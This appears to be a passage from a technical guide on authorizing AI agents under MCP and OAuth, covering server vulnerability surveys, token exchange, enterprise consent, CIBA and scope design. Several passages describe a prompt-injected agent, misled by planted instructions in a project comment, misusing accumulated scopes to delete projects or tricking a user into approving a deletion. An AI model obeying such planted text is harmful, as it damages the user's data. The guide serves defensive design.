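The July 2026 revision also recommends that clients describe themselves in every request. The description is useful for logging and tracing faults, but the client writes it, so a gate shouldn't treat it as proof of identity.

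### What a test of 119 servers found

In a May 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested how MCP servers handle this in practice. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index machines on the internet, sent each one an MCP handshake, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. They checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one false match. Of the 7,973 live servers, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

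The detailed tests covered only 119 of the OAuth servers. The researchers needed servers that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand at every server would have taken too long, and only 1,118 did. From these they removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to require no authentication, 573 that they couldn't test and 7 that behaved abnormally.

On these 119 servers they looked for nine types of flaw. Their software watched the traffic between a coding assistant and each server, altered some requests and raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked every alert by hand and confirmed 325 flaws. (The paper's counts for the nine types add up to 335, so the total is slightly uncertain.) Every server had at least one. The types fall into four categories:

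| Category | What goes wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | The server lets an anonymous client register any callback address, or accepts client IDs that it never issued | 115 (96.6%) |
| Clients that can't keep secrets | The server doesn't insist on PKCE with hashing, or the consent page doesn't show where the code will go | 102 (85.7%) |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The server checks callback addresses loosely, accepts a code twice, or fails to tie a login to the browser session that began it | 34 (28.6%) |
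| Onward connections | The server connects the user to a further service and loses some of the protection on the way | 18 (15.1%) |

Many of these flaws can give an attacker a token for somebody else's account. The team reported the flaws it confirmed had practical impact, and nine received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security vulnerabilities. Seven of the nine concerned open registration. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over a real user's.

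All 119 of these servers had a flaw, but they make up only about 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey and 1.5% of all the live ones. They also weren't a random sample, because the researchers selected servers that supported dynamic registration, the most common source of flaws. A server that accepts only clients registered in advance can't have this kind of registration flaw. The servers that couldn't be tested also included 316 with strict enterprise access controls, which may well be better protected.

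The most common flaw Zhou and colleagues found, present in 114 servers, was accepting any callback address from an anonymous client. But open registration exists to admit clients the server has no record of, and a web-based client will naturally register an unfamiliar address. The figure therefore reflects the design of dynamic registration as much as careless programming, which is a good argument for the decision to deprecate it.

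The developers have less excuse for failing to enforce PKCE, which the protocol has required clients to use since March 2025. Of the 119 servers, 81 accepted logins without it or with the plain method. Even leaving registration aside, 102 servers failed either to enforce PKCE properly or to show users where the code would go. Ordinary OAuth has a poor record too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

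### Why another audit found far less OAuth

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an audit published in August, covered 414 internet-facing MCP servers, and 380 of them (91.8%) had no OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines the servers with no authentication and those with a fixed token or key.

The 91.8% figure covers servers without OAuth, which may still require a key, so it is not comparable with the 40.55% that had no authentication. Padilla sometimes conflates the two categories, at one point calling 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated" servers. In the one scan that counted the two separately, 106 of 464 confirmed servers, or about 23%, offered tools without requiring any credential.

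That leaves a gap of about 22 percentage points, and sampling could account for most or all of it. Padilla's scanner sent each candidate a handshake with no credentials and confirmed a server for the audit only if the handshake succeeded. An MCP server that follows the authorization flow is supposed to refuse a client without a token, so the audit tended to exclude servers that used OAuth correctly.

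A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the proportions that Zhou and colleagues found, about 30 of every 100 servers would use OAuth and 70 would not. If the scanner excluded 24 of the 30 and none of the others, 70 of the remaining 76 (92%) would lack OAuth. The real exclusions were certainly less clear-cut, since some servers that use keys would also have refused the handshake. Padilla acknowledges that the excluded servers may differ from the audited ones and that the size of the bias is unknown. Zhou and colleagues also required a valid reply to a handshake, so they may have missed some strict servers too.

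The two surveys also looked in different places. Padilla combined eleven sources, including code-sharing sites, software package registries and directories of MCP servers, where hobby projects and experiments are common. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines and counted each combination of internet address and port separately, so one large deployment could appear several times. They later removed 387 duplicates from 1,118 servers, which suggests that this happened often.

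Padilla's explanation for the missing authentication seems right, whatever the exact rate. MCP started on single computers, where the operating system keeps other people out. A server built with the standard setup steps has no authentication by default, even when the developer puts it online. Padilla recommends that MCP's software kits turn OAuth on by default for internet servers, so that developers have to choose to turn it off.

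### Staff accounts or short-lived workloads

Authentication establishes that a caller matches an identity the service knows. Companies disagree about what kind of identity an agent should have. They could treat an agent much like an employee, with a directory entry, a responsible manager, regular access reviews and a leaving date. Or they could treat it as a workload, which gets a credential when it starts and loses it soon after it stops.

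Microsoft's practice of giving each agent a directory identity and a human sponsor is closer to the staff model. An executive of the security company Mitiga makes a similar case in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He recommends that companies keep an inventory of every agent, recording who owns it, what it can reach and which model it runs on. People need to know whom to call when an agent does damage, especially if it works for weeks, as in South's example of an agent that sets up a new employee.

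Kasselman and colleagues take the opposite view in a draft with a section titled "Agents are workloads". They see no need to invent a separate system for agents, because companies already issue, renew and withdraw credentials automatically for large numbers of short-lived programs. A human resources process is too slow for agents that exist for ten minutes. Short-lived credentials also reduce the harm when someone forgets to remove an agent, because its credential soon expires.

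Most of the participants have something to sell. Microsoft sells the Entra identity service. The workload draft comes from employees of Okta and Ping Identity, which sell identity software; Defakto, which sells workload identity; AWS and Zscaler, which sell access controls among other things; and OpenAI, which makes agents. Mitiga would also gain if companies spent more on monitoring. The workload draft relies on open standards that any vendor can implement, so it's less self-serving than a proposal for a new product would be.

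The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. The Mitiga executive also wants agents to have short-lived credentials, and Kasselman and colleagues also require every agent to have a unique, stable identifier that appears in the audit log. The main question is which things should have a permanent record. The reporting agent runs 365 times a year. If each run splits its work among 20 helper copies, that makes 7,300 short-lived programs a year, and giving each a directory account would bring back the clutter that dynamic registration caused. But if all the copies share one identity and nothing else distinguishes them, the company can't tell which copy made a bad request, or stop only that copy.

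A sensible compromise is to register the agent once, with a named owner, and give each running copy its own short-lived credential and log identifier. The owner can then retire the agent as a whole, and an investigator can trace a request to the copy that made it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which doesn't sell identity products, is moving towards a similar combination. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) asked organisations how they use agents, what new problems agents bring compared with other software, and which standards they apply. It received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. On 27 October NIST released ten design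 principles. Under these principles, each agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, which is close to the staff model. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, as in the workload model. NIST acknowledges that existing standards don't yet meet all ten principles, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

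@IT's Japanese report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes an earlier post, from August, in which NIST objects to users handing their own credentials to an agent. This is the usual objection to impersonation. NIST also warns about agents that run on a user's computer with all the permissions of the user's account. A company will struggle to keep such an agent in a central register.

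Neither model fits Maya's outside agent if she installed it herself, because it has no entry in the project company's directory and doesn't run on a platform that could confirm its identity to the project service. According to @IT, NIST regards the problem of telling people from agents in consumer settings as unresolved, with work on standards still at an early stage. For now, the project service can check the domain behind the agent's metadata document, show Maya that domain and the callback address, and grant the agent only the access it would risk giving an impostor.

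## Issuing a token that names both the user and the agent

Once the authorization server has identified the client requesting a token, it can record that client in the token. In the token that Maya's outside agent holds, `client_id` identifies the agent's application, which is enough if the application runs only one agent. But suppose the application, `outside-agent-17`, runs two agents, one that updates tasks and one that writes summaries. Both use the same client ID, so the project API can't tell them apart. During a token exchange, an authorization server can add an actor claim (`act`) that names the particular agent.

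### Exchanging one token for another

RFC 8693 defines token exchange, in which a client gives the authorization server a token it already has and receives a different one. The RFC does not require the server to authenticate clients, but warns that without authentication anyone who steals a token can trade it for others. The project service should therefore require authentication. The example below assumes that the outside agent is a confidential client whose maker handles tokens on its own servers.

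1. The application authenticates to the authorization server and sends two tokens. The subject token represents Maya, and the actor token identifies the agent that will act for her. The request also gives the API and the scopes that the application wants.
2. The server validates both tokens.
3. The server decides whether this agent may act for Maya. The subject token may contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party that is allowed to become the actor. Without that claim, the server has to rely on its own policy.
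4. The server returns a new token, along with its type and usually its lifetime. If the scopes differ from those in the request, the response must list them. If the server rejects either token, it answers `invalid_request`. If it won't issue a token for that API, it should answer `invalid_target`.

The main fields of the request are:

```text
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
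subject_token      = (the token that Maya approved)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token        = (a signed token that identifies task-agent)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience           = api.projects.example
scope              = projects:read tasks:write
```

Before the exchange, the token that Maya approved has these claims:

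```json
{
  "iss": "auth.projects.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "api.projects.example",
  "client_id": "outside-agent-17",
  "scope": "projects:read tasks:write",
  "exp": 1791194400,
  "may_act": { "iss": "id.agentmaker.example", "sub": "task-agent" }
}
```

After the exchange, the application holds this one:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.projects.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "api.projects.example",
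  "client_id": "outside-agent-17",
  "scope": "projects:read tasks:write",
  "exp": 1791192900,
  "act": { "iss": "id.agentmaker.example", "sub": "task-agent" }
}
```

The new token expires at 09:35 instead of 10:00. Maya is still the subject, so the API applies her permissions, but it can now also limit or block the task agent separately. However, the project service has to trust the maker to identify the acting agent correctly, because the maker's identity server issued the actor token.

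If the application leaves out the actor token, the result may name only Maya:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.projects.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "api.projects.example",
  "scope": "projects:read tasks:write",
  "exp": 1791192900
}
```

This is impersonation, with the drawbacks already described. Even if the application sends an actor token, the authorization server's policy determines whether the issued token contains `act`, so the project service has to configure its server to add the claim.

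The exchange doesn't cancel the original token. A faulty application could keep using it until ten o'clock, and the API would have no record of which agent was acting. One remedy is to make the original token valid only for exchanges. In the appendix to RFC 8693, the subject tokens have the authorization server as their audience, so an API that checks audiences would reject them.

A client should also request a token for one API at a time. If it requests `read` and `delete` at both a project API and a files API, it is requesting all four combinations, even if it needs `delete` only at the files API.

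### Adding a second agent

Suppose the task agent asks the summary agent to write up the week's progress. The application exchanges the task agent's token for another, this time with an actor token for the summary agent:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.projects.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "api.projects.example",
  "client_id": "outside-agent-17",
  "scope": "projects:read tasks:write",
  "exp": 1791192900,
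  "act": {
    "iss": "id.agentmaker.example",
    "sub": "summary-agent",
    "act": {
      "iss": "id.agentmaker.example",
      "sub": "task-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. These entries only establish identity, so putting an earlier `exp` inside `act` to give the agent less time does not shorten the token's lifetime.

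Under RFC 8693, when the project API decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, here the summary agent. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". So if an administrator tells the API to block the task agent, the API will still accept this token, even though the task agent started the work. The administrator should also tell the authorization server to stop exchanging the task agent's tokens. The server can then refuse the second exchange, because the task agent is still the current actor in the token that the application presents.

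### Why a recorded chain doesn't reduce permissions

The summary agent only needs to read projects, but its token also contains `tasks:write`. Even though the chain of actors is complete and correct, the agent can change Maya's tasks. If it reads a comment in which a stranger has planted instructions, it could misuse this permission, which it doesn't need for its work.

The `act` and `scope` claims are separate, so the permissions didn't shrink. Jones and colleagues suggest using scopes to restrict delegated rights, but their standard doesn't require each new token to have fewer permissions than the last. In both exchanges in the appendix, the client doesn't ask for particular scopes, and the new token has all the scopes of the old one.

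An authorization server that wants permissions to shrink has to apply a rule of its own, such as:

```text
new scopes = old scopes ∩ requested scopes ∩ scopes this actor may have
```

If the policy allows the summary agent only `projects:read`, its token will contain only that scope, even if the application requests both. The rule also prevents a later agent from regaining a scope that an earlier exchange removed.

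The chain's accuracy also depends on the authorization server, which signs the whole token once. The earlier agents don't sign their own entries, so if the server copies the chain incorrectly or drops an agent, the signature will still verify. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 doesn't define interoperable rules for preserving and validating a chain across exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ partly in how many actors they disclose. An April draft of these profiles, published through the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, also defines when a service may treat earlier actors as authoritative. A verified chain would still only establish which agents took part, so the server would have to narrow the scopes separately.

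*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic problem. Existing specifications represent actors inconsistently across different kinds of token and have no common way to classify them. An API may therefore have no way to determine whether `task-agent` in the `act` claim refers to an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person.

### When the employer consents

So far Maya has approved the agent's access herself. In a workplace, this means each employee connects each agent to each service. The employer may not know about these connections, because the ordinary OAuth flow bypasses the employer's identity provider, the system where staff sign in.

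MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension gives that decision to the employer. It uses a signed assertion called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), defined by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*. Suppose Maya's employer uses one identity provider for both the outside agent and the project service:

1. Maya signs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, and the application receives an ID token.
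2. The application sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG for the project service.
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this application. It then applies the administrator's policy on whether this application may act for Maya at that service, and with which scopes.
4. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues the ID-JAG. It may grant fewer scopes than the application requested.
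5. The application authenticates to the project service's authorization server and presents the ID-JAG. The server checks the signature, the audience and that the `client_id` matches the authenticated application, and finds Maya's account.
6. The server applies its own policy and issues an ordinary access token for the project API.

The ID-JAG might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.employer.example",
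  "sub": "employee-0093",
  "aud": "auth.projects.example",
  "client_id": "outside-agent-17",
  "scope": "projects:read tasks:write",
  "jti": "a81f03",
  "iat": 1791190800,
  "exp": 1791191100
}
```

This ID-JAG's audience is the authorization server, so the project API should reject it. `jti` uniquely identifies the assertion, and `iat` is the time it was issued. The ID-JAG lasts five minutes.

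The administrator consents by setting the policy. Maya signs in on her employer's usual page, perhaps with a second factor, and can then use the approved services. According to InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026), the aim is to replace the consent prompt for each server with a single sign-in. For consumer products, the Model Context Protocol documentation still describes individual authorization as ideal, because it lets people control what accesses their data.

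Central control also makes mistakes larger. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, describes access based on employees' existing roles and groups. Suppose an administrator allows the outside agent to request `projects:delete` for everyone in an operations group with 600 members. The agent can now obtain the deletion scope for any of the 600 who sign in to it, and none of them sees a consent screen where they could refuse. The agent still can't delete projects that the employee couldn't, but many employees can probably delete projects they would never have let an agent touch. With individual consent, a careless click would have exposed only that employee's account. Administrators also tend to set up such groups to decide what people may open, which is a poor guide to what an agent should do unsupervised.

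The project service can limit the damage because its own authorization server may narrow or refuse what the identity provider approved. For example, it could withhold `projects:delete` from any token based on an ID-JAG and require Maya's direct consent for that scope.

In return, the employer can see and withdraw access in one place. The identity provider applies its policy again whenever the application needs a new ID-JAG, so an agent may lose access soon after Maya changes department. How soon depends mainly on the project service. In one example from Parecki and colleagues, the ID-JAG lasts 300 seconds, but the access token obtained with it lasts 86,400 seconds (one day). If Maya changed department just after the agent received such a token, the agent could keep working for almost a day. The project service should issue access tokens that expire much sooner.

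Parecki and colleagues recommend this method only for confidential clients, so an agent that manages its own tokens on Maya's laptop should use the ordinary consent flow. The project company can't use it to connect its built-in assistant to its own API if both are in the same security domain.

Enterprise-managed authorization also does not yet distinguish two agents that share a client ID. An ID-JAG may contain an `act` claim, but Parecki and colleagues leave the handling of actor tokens to later specifications. They warn that a client could combine a valid user token with an unrelated agent's token and obtain an assertion that overstates the agent's authority.

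### Asking for approval when the user is away

Both flows begin with Maya at a browser. If her agent needs another permission while she is on a train, it can use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which sends the request to her phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, describe the procedure:

1. The agent's application authenticates to the authorization server. It sends the scopes it wants and exactly one hint about who the user is, such as Maya's email address. It may add a short "binding message" for her to read.
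2. The server returns a request ID at once and contacts Maya on her phone.
3. Maya authenticates on the phone and approves or declines.
4. If she approves, the application receives the tokens. Depending on how it registered, it checks with the server repeatedly, waits for a notification and then collects them, or has the server send them directly.

CIBA was designed for somewhat different situations. In one of the specification's examples, a bank teller authenticates a customer in the branch. The customer can compare the binding message on the teller's screen with the one on their phone to confirm that both belong to the same transaction. When an agent makes a request while Maya is on a train, she has no second screen to compare with her phone.

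The application could use the message to explain the request, for example "Delete project Harbour". It should build this text from the pending operation rather than let the language model write it, because an agent misled by a planted comment could ask Maya to approve a harmless-sounding "clean-up". Even if the message is accurate, the `projects:delete` token Maya approves may also work for other projects unless the service ties it to Harbour.

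CIBA can return a refresh token, which would turn one approval on a phone into lasting access, so the project service shouldn't issue one for deletions. An application that knows Maya's email address could also send her repeated requests until she approves one out of fatigue. The specification allows the server to require a secret user code before it contacts her phone. This helps against strangers, but Maya would have to give her agent the code in advance so that the agent could reach her while she is away.

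### A token for the nightly agent

The reporting agent has no user to ask, so it uses the client credentials grant. Apart from proof of the agent's identity, the request can be as short as this:

```text
grant_type = client_credentials
scope      = projects:read summaries:write
```

It receives a token like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.projects.example",
  "sub": "nightly-report",
  "aud": "api.projects.example",
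  "client_id": "nightly-report",
  "scope": "projects:read summaries:write",
  "exp": 1791253800
}
```

The token has no `act` claim because the agent isn't acting for anyone. The agent doesn't need a refresh token, since it can authenticate again whenever it needs a new access token. Because `sub` contains a client ID, the project service should ensure that no client ID can match a user ID. Otherwise an API that looks up `sub` in its list of users could give the agent access to a user's account.

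If Maya later asks the reporting agent for a summary of her own projects, the agent can use a token exchange to get a token with her as the subject, provided she has authorized it. Adding her name to a request that uses the agent's own token isn't enough, because the name would only be text supplied by the client.

### A delegation that the user signs

In all these methods, the service relies on an authorization server or identity provider to confirm that Maya delegated her authority. In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed that the user should sign the delegation. Maya would sign in to an OpenID provider, which is a server that confirms users' identities, and register her agent there. The agent would then use three tokens:

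- **The user's ID token** identifies Maya, as in an ordinary login.
- **The agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's capabilities, its limitations and its relationships with other AI systems.
- **The delegation token** authorizes this agent to act for Maya. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each. It should also specify when it expires or where a service can check whether she has revoked it, and it can list limits on what the agent may do.

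South and colleagues give an example of how describing the agent could help. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal and gets access to a patient's full record. The record includes a video assessment that the agent can't process, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent-ID token had stated that the agent could only read text, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. An `act` claim that contains only a name wouldn't give the portal this information. The portal would still need a reason to believe the description, since the agent's maker might have written it.

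Maya's signature would give the project service evidence that doesn't depend only on the authorization server. But she would need a signing key, and software to store, use and replace it. An application would probably sign for her when she clicked a button, so a valid signature wouldn't prove that she had read the limits.

The proposal also expects outside services to check the user's ID token, although ID tokens aren't meant for them. Parecki and colleagues use a separate assertion for this reason. As an alternative, South and colleagues consider digital credentials that the user holds and shows directly to services. These credentials could reveal less about Maya, but OpenID Connect has better-tested ways to renew tokens, revoke them and restrict their audience.

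### What is ready to use

The methods range from established standards to research proposals:

| Mechanism | Status | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Client credentials grant | Part of the OAuth 2.0 standard | Widely available for software that acts as itself |
| Token exchange and the `act` claim | Internet standards-track specification (Proposed Standard) since January 2020 | ID-JAG builds on token exchange, but `act` is optional |
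| CIBA | Final OpenID specification since September 2021 | Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* documents it for the company's PingOne product |
| ID-JAG | IETF working-group draft | Early products and software libraries |
| Enterprise-managed authorization | Stable MCP extension | Anthropic's Claude has an implementation |
| Verifiable actor chains and a common actor profile | Drafts from April and June 2026 | Still proposals |
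| Agent-ID and delegation tokens | Research proposal from January 2025 | Still a proposal |

The MCP extension is stable, but the specifications it depends on can still change. ID-JAG builds on another draft, about carrying identity between organisations, which the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* listed at version 14 in June. Version 04 of ID-JAG is dated 21 May 2026, while a software library's documentation, Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, cites version 06. Two products that support ID-JAG may therefore follow different versions.

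The flow works only if the identity provider, the agent's application and the service's authorization server are all compatible. A group in the Model Context Protocol project collects results from particular combinations. Before it turns off the ordinary consent flow, Maya's employer should test its own combination, including what happens when an administrator withdraws access.

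## Defining scopes that fit an agent's task

A token can correctly identify both the user and the agent and still permit far more than the task needs. The amount of excess access depends largely on which scopes the service offers, and its developers may have defined those years before any agent called the API.

### Writing the scope list

It is tempting to begin with the names. A team decides that its API needs `read` and `write`, and every new operation goes under whichever seems closer. A better starting point is a list of everything the API can do. The team can then group the operations that a user would be about equally willing to hand to an agent. For the project service, the result might be:

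| Scope | Tools that need it | Likely harm from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| `projects:read` | `list_projects`, `get_project` | Someone learns what a project contains |
| `tasks:write` | `update_task`, `add_comment` | Wrong entries, which people can correct |
| `projects:edit` | `rename_project`, `edit_description`, `set_deadline`, `set_status` | Confusion and missed dates |
| `members:manage` | `add_member`, `remove_member`, `change_owner` | An outsider gets access that outlasts the token |
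| `projects:archive` | `archive_project` | A project disappears until someone restores it |
| `projects:delete` | `delete_project` | Permanent loss |

Wildcards such as `projects:*` are risky partly because they also cover operations added later. If the company adds `export_project`, every agent that holds the wildcard can use it immediately, though no user agreed to exports. A broad scope such as `projects:write` has the same problem whenever developers add an operation to it. Developers should therefore create a new scope for any operation with a new kind of consequence.

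The middle column maps each tool (a function the service offers to the model) to the scope it needs. This is simple if each tool does one thing. If a single `manage_project` tool could rename, archive or delete a project, the server would have to work out the scope from each call's arguments. The Model Context Protocol specification allows this, but separate tools are easier to check.

Clients also benefit from knowing which scopes each operation requires before they call anything. Jia and Peng (2026) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* that MCP has no standard place for this information. Some products provide it themselves. For example, WunderGraph, which makes software for running APIs, offers a tool that tells the model which scopes an operation requires.

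### What a scope leaves open

Suppose the service had kept one broad scope, `projects:write`, for the eight operations that now fall under editing, membership and archiving. Maya asks the built-in assistant to move Harbour's deadline, and the intersection rule leaves the assistant nine projects that it may change for her. The task needs one operation on one project, but the token permits many more combinations:

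```text
projects:write           8 operations × 9 projects = 72 pairs
projects:edit            4 operations × 9 projects = 36 pairs
a deadline-only scope    1 operation  × 9 projects =  9 pairs
what the task needs      1 operation  × 1 project  =  1 pair
```

Splitting the scope by operation reduces what the agent can do from 72 pairs of project and operation to nine. Reducing nine to one would require a separate scope for each operation on each project, so a company with 500 projects and eight operations would need 4,000 scopes. Even a scope that covered only Harbour's deadline wouldn't restrict the change to the date Maya wanted, so the agent could move the deadline to 2035.

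Counting pairs also treats every operation as equally harmful, although changing a project's owner is more serious than renaming it. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined how this affects real scope lists, using tasks generated from the tables in which Google and Microsoft publish the operations each permission allows. Xu counted a set of permissions as minimal if it was enough for the task and no other sufficient set allowed only some of the same operations. About 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's cloud services, had at least two minimal sets, none of which contained another, compared with 3.2% on Google.

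An agent can read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two scopes. The BigQuery scope covers only BigQuery and related services and allows 286 operations, of which 144 change something. Google's general read-only scope allows 565 operations, of which 61 change something by Xu's count. A company that worries about damage would choose the general scope, and one that worries about leaks would choose the BigQuery scope. A single risk grade can hide such differences. Microsoft gives its top privilege level to two permissions that each allow listing and creating OAuth permission grants, though one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11.

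Xu derived the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't show how often a working agent runs into this problem. But the method is useful to anyone who maintains a scope list. The vendor could remove between 41% and 67% of the competing pairs by adding intermediate scopes. The project company could look for tasks where an agent has to choose between two badly fitting scopes, and add one that fits.

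### Asking for more during the work

An agent doesn't need all its scopes at the start. In step-up authorization, it begins with a few and asks for others when a request fails. Under the MCP revision of July 2026, the exchange with Maya's outside agent would go like this:

1. The agent's first call carries no token, so the service's 401 reply lists the scopes that the request needs:

```text
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
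WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="projects:read",
                  resource_metadata="(address of the metadata document)"
```

2. The client requests `projects:read`, Maya consents, and the agent starts reading.
3. Later the agent tries to move a deadline. Its token is valid but lacks the scope, so the service answers with status 403:

```text
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
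                  scope="projects:edit",
                  resource_metadata="(address of the metadata document)",
                  error_description="Changing a deadline needs projects:edit"
```

4. The client adds the new scope to those it had before and requests `projects:read projects:edit`.
5. Maya consents again, and the client retries the call with the new token. If the call still fails after a few attempts, the client should give up.

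If the 401 reply lists no scopes, the client requests everything in the service's published `scopes_supported` list. That list should therefore contain only the scopes that basic use requires. If a developer includes every scope for completeness, agents will ask for `projects:delete` when they first connect. The 403 reply should list all the scopes an operation needs at once, because listing missing scopes one at a time makes the user go through several consent screens for one action.

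MCP lets a client that acts on its own behalf, such as a nightly reporting agent, either attempt step-up authorization or stop. Stopping seems wiser, since an unexpected 403 means that the agent is misconfigured or is trying something outside its job.

Clients request the union of old and new scopes because the 403 reply only has to cover the current operation. If a client requested `projects:edit` alone and replaced its old token with the new one, the agent's next read would fail unless editing included reading. The client would then request `projects:read` alone and lose the ability to edit, and this loop could continue indefinitely. The service could prevent it by repeating the client's earlier scopes in each reply. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* argues that this is the client's job, because the server determines what each operation needs while the client keeps track of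 the scopes it has accumulated. The July specification also makes accumulation the client's responsibility.

For the earlier scopes in the union, one passage of the specification refers to those previously granted, but the step-up procedure refers to those previously requested. If Maya refused `members:manage` in the morning but approved the rest, a client that follows the procedure literally will include it again in every later request. It would be better to carry forward only the scopes she approved.

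### How permissions pile up

The step-up procedure has steps for adding scopes and none for giving them back. Over one long day, the outside agent's token might grow like this:

```text
09:00  projects:read
09:20  projects:read tasks:write
11:45  projects:read tasks:write projects:edit
15:10  projects:read tasks:write projects:edit projects:delete
```

Every addition was reasonable, and Maya approved each one for a particular job. But if the agent reads a comment at half past three that contains planted instructions, it can still delete projects, even though the clean-up that required deletion ended twenty minutes earlier.

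In Xu's simulation of 23,448 workflows on Google's APIs, a program that took the narrowest scope at each step ended with more permissions than the whole workflow required in only 0.5% to 1.2% of cases. Requesting scopes step by step therefore needn't leave an agent with excess permissions within one task. The simulation didn't cover an agent that starts a second task with the same token, which is how the deletion scope here remains available after the task that needed it.

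Jia and Peng recommend that an agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step, and revoke its tokens when the workflow ends. This helps if somebody steals the narrower token. It helps less if the agent is hijacked, because requesting fewer permissions doesn't change what the user has already authorized, as Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*. If the agent's application still holds a refresh token for the original grant, it may be able to get the deletion scope back without asking Maya.

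A separate grant is safer for dangerous scopes. The application would request only `projects:delete`, get a token that expires in a few minutes and has no refresh token, and discard it after the deletion. Its everyday token would never contain that scope. This departs from the union rule, so the project service would have to support it deliberately and explain it to agent developers.

### How often to ask

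Fine-grained scopes and short-lived grants protect the user only if she reads the consent screens. Chen and colleagues describe a home with hundreds of connected devices, where precise permissions could mean a list of thousands of scopes, which they call "scope explosion". In their picnic example, the problem is instead that the user can only grant or deny the request, when she may want to know which park the assistant has chosen or whether there is a fee.

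Jia and Peng note that an agent interrupts the user repeatedly if it requests each scope only when needed. If it requests them all at once, the user may approve a long list without understanding it, which they call "user blind signing". Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that people can't practically check a stream of individual tool calls and therefore turn on automatic approval.

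These arguments are plausible, but Sharma and colleagues did no study with human subjects, and neither draft backs its claim with measurements of users. Of the 100 test tasks in Sharma and colleagues' work, 44 required at least three tool calls and 26 required at least five, so a user who approved each call separately would have a lot of prompts to read. Step-up authorization would produce fewer, because the user is prompted only when a scope is missing, and one scope can cover many calls.

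Scopes that draw too few distinctions may be the more common problem at present. In February 2026, a user of the coding program Cursor reported that it offered no way to approve an extra scope during a session, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process (gurudatta-stripe, 2026, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*). Someone who offered to pass the report to Cursor's team replied that they had trouble finding an MCP server with such scopes, because every server they used gave the agent the same permissions as the account. This is one forum exchange, and Cursor may have changed since.

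*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging authorization systems not only on the attacks they stop but also on wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users. The project service could start by recording how long people spend on each consent screen and how often they decline. If nearly everyone approves `members:manage` within a second or two, the screen adds little protection, and the service should rely more on the agent's policy.

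Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to separate scopes where the potential harm changes. Maya probably doesn't need separate prompts for renaming a project and editing its description, but she does need one before an agent adds an outsider. Jia and Peng suggest grouping the permissions on the screen by workflow step, with a separate confirmation for risky ones. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* adds that the screen should explain whether a less intrusive alternative exists, which a list of scope names can't show.

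### Naming the project and the limit

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues also known as RFC 9396, lets a client describe a permission in more detail than a scope name allows. Much of the demand came from banking, where a customer needs to approve a payment of a certain amount to a certain merchant. The client puts the details into a parameter called `authorization_details`. For Harbour's deadline, it could contain:

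```json
[
  {
    "type": "project_change",
    "actions": ["set_deadline"],
    "identifier": "harbour",
    "latest_deadline": "2026-10-30"
  }
]
```

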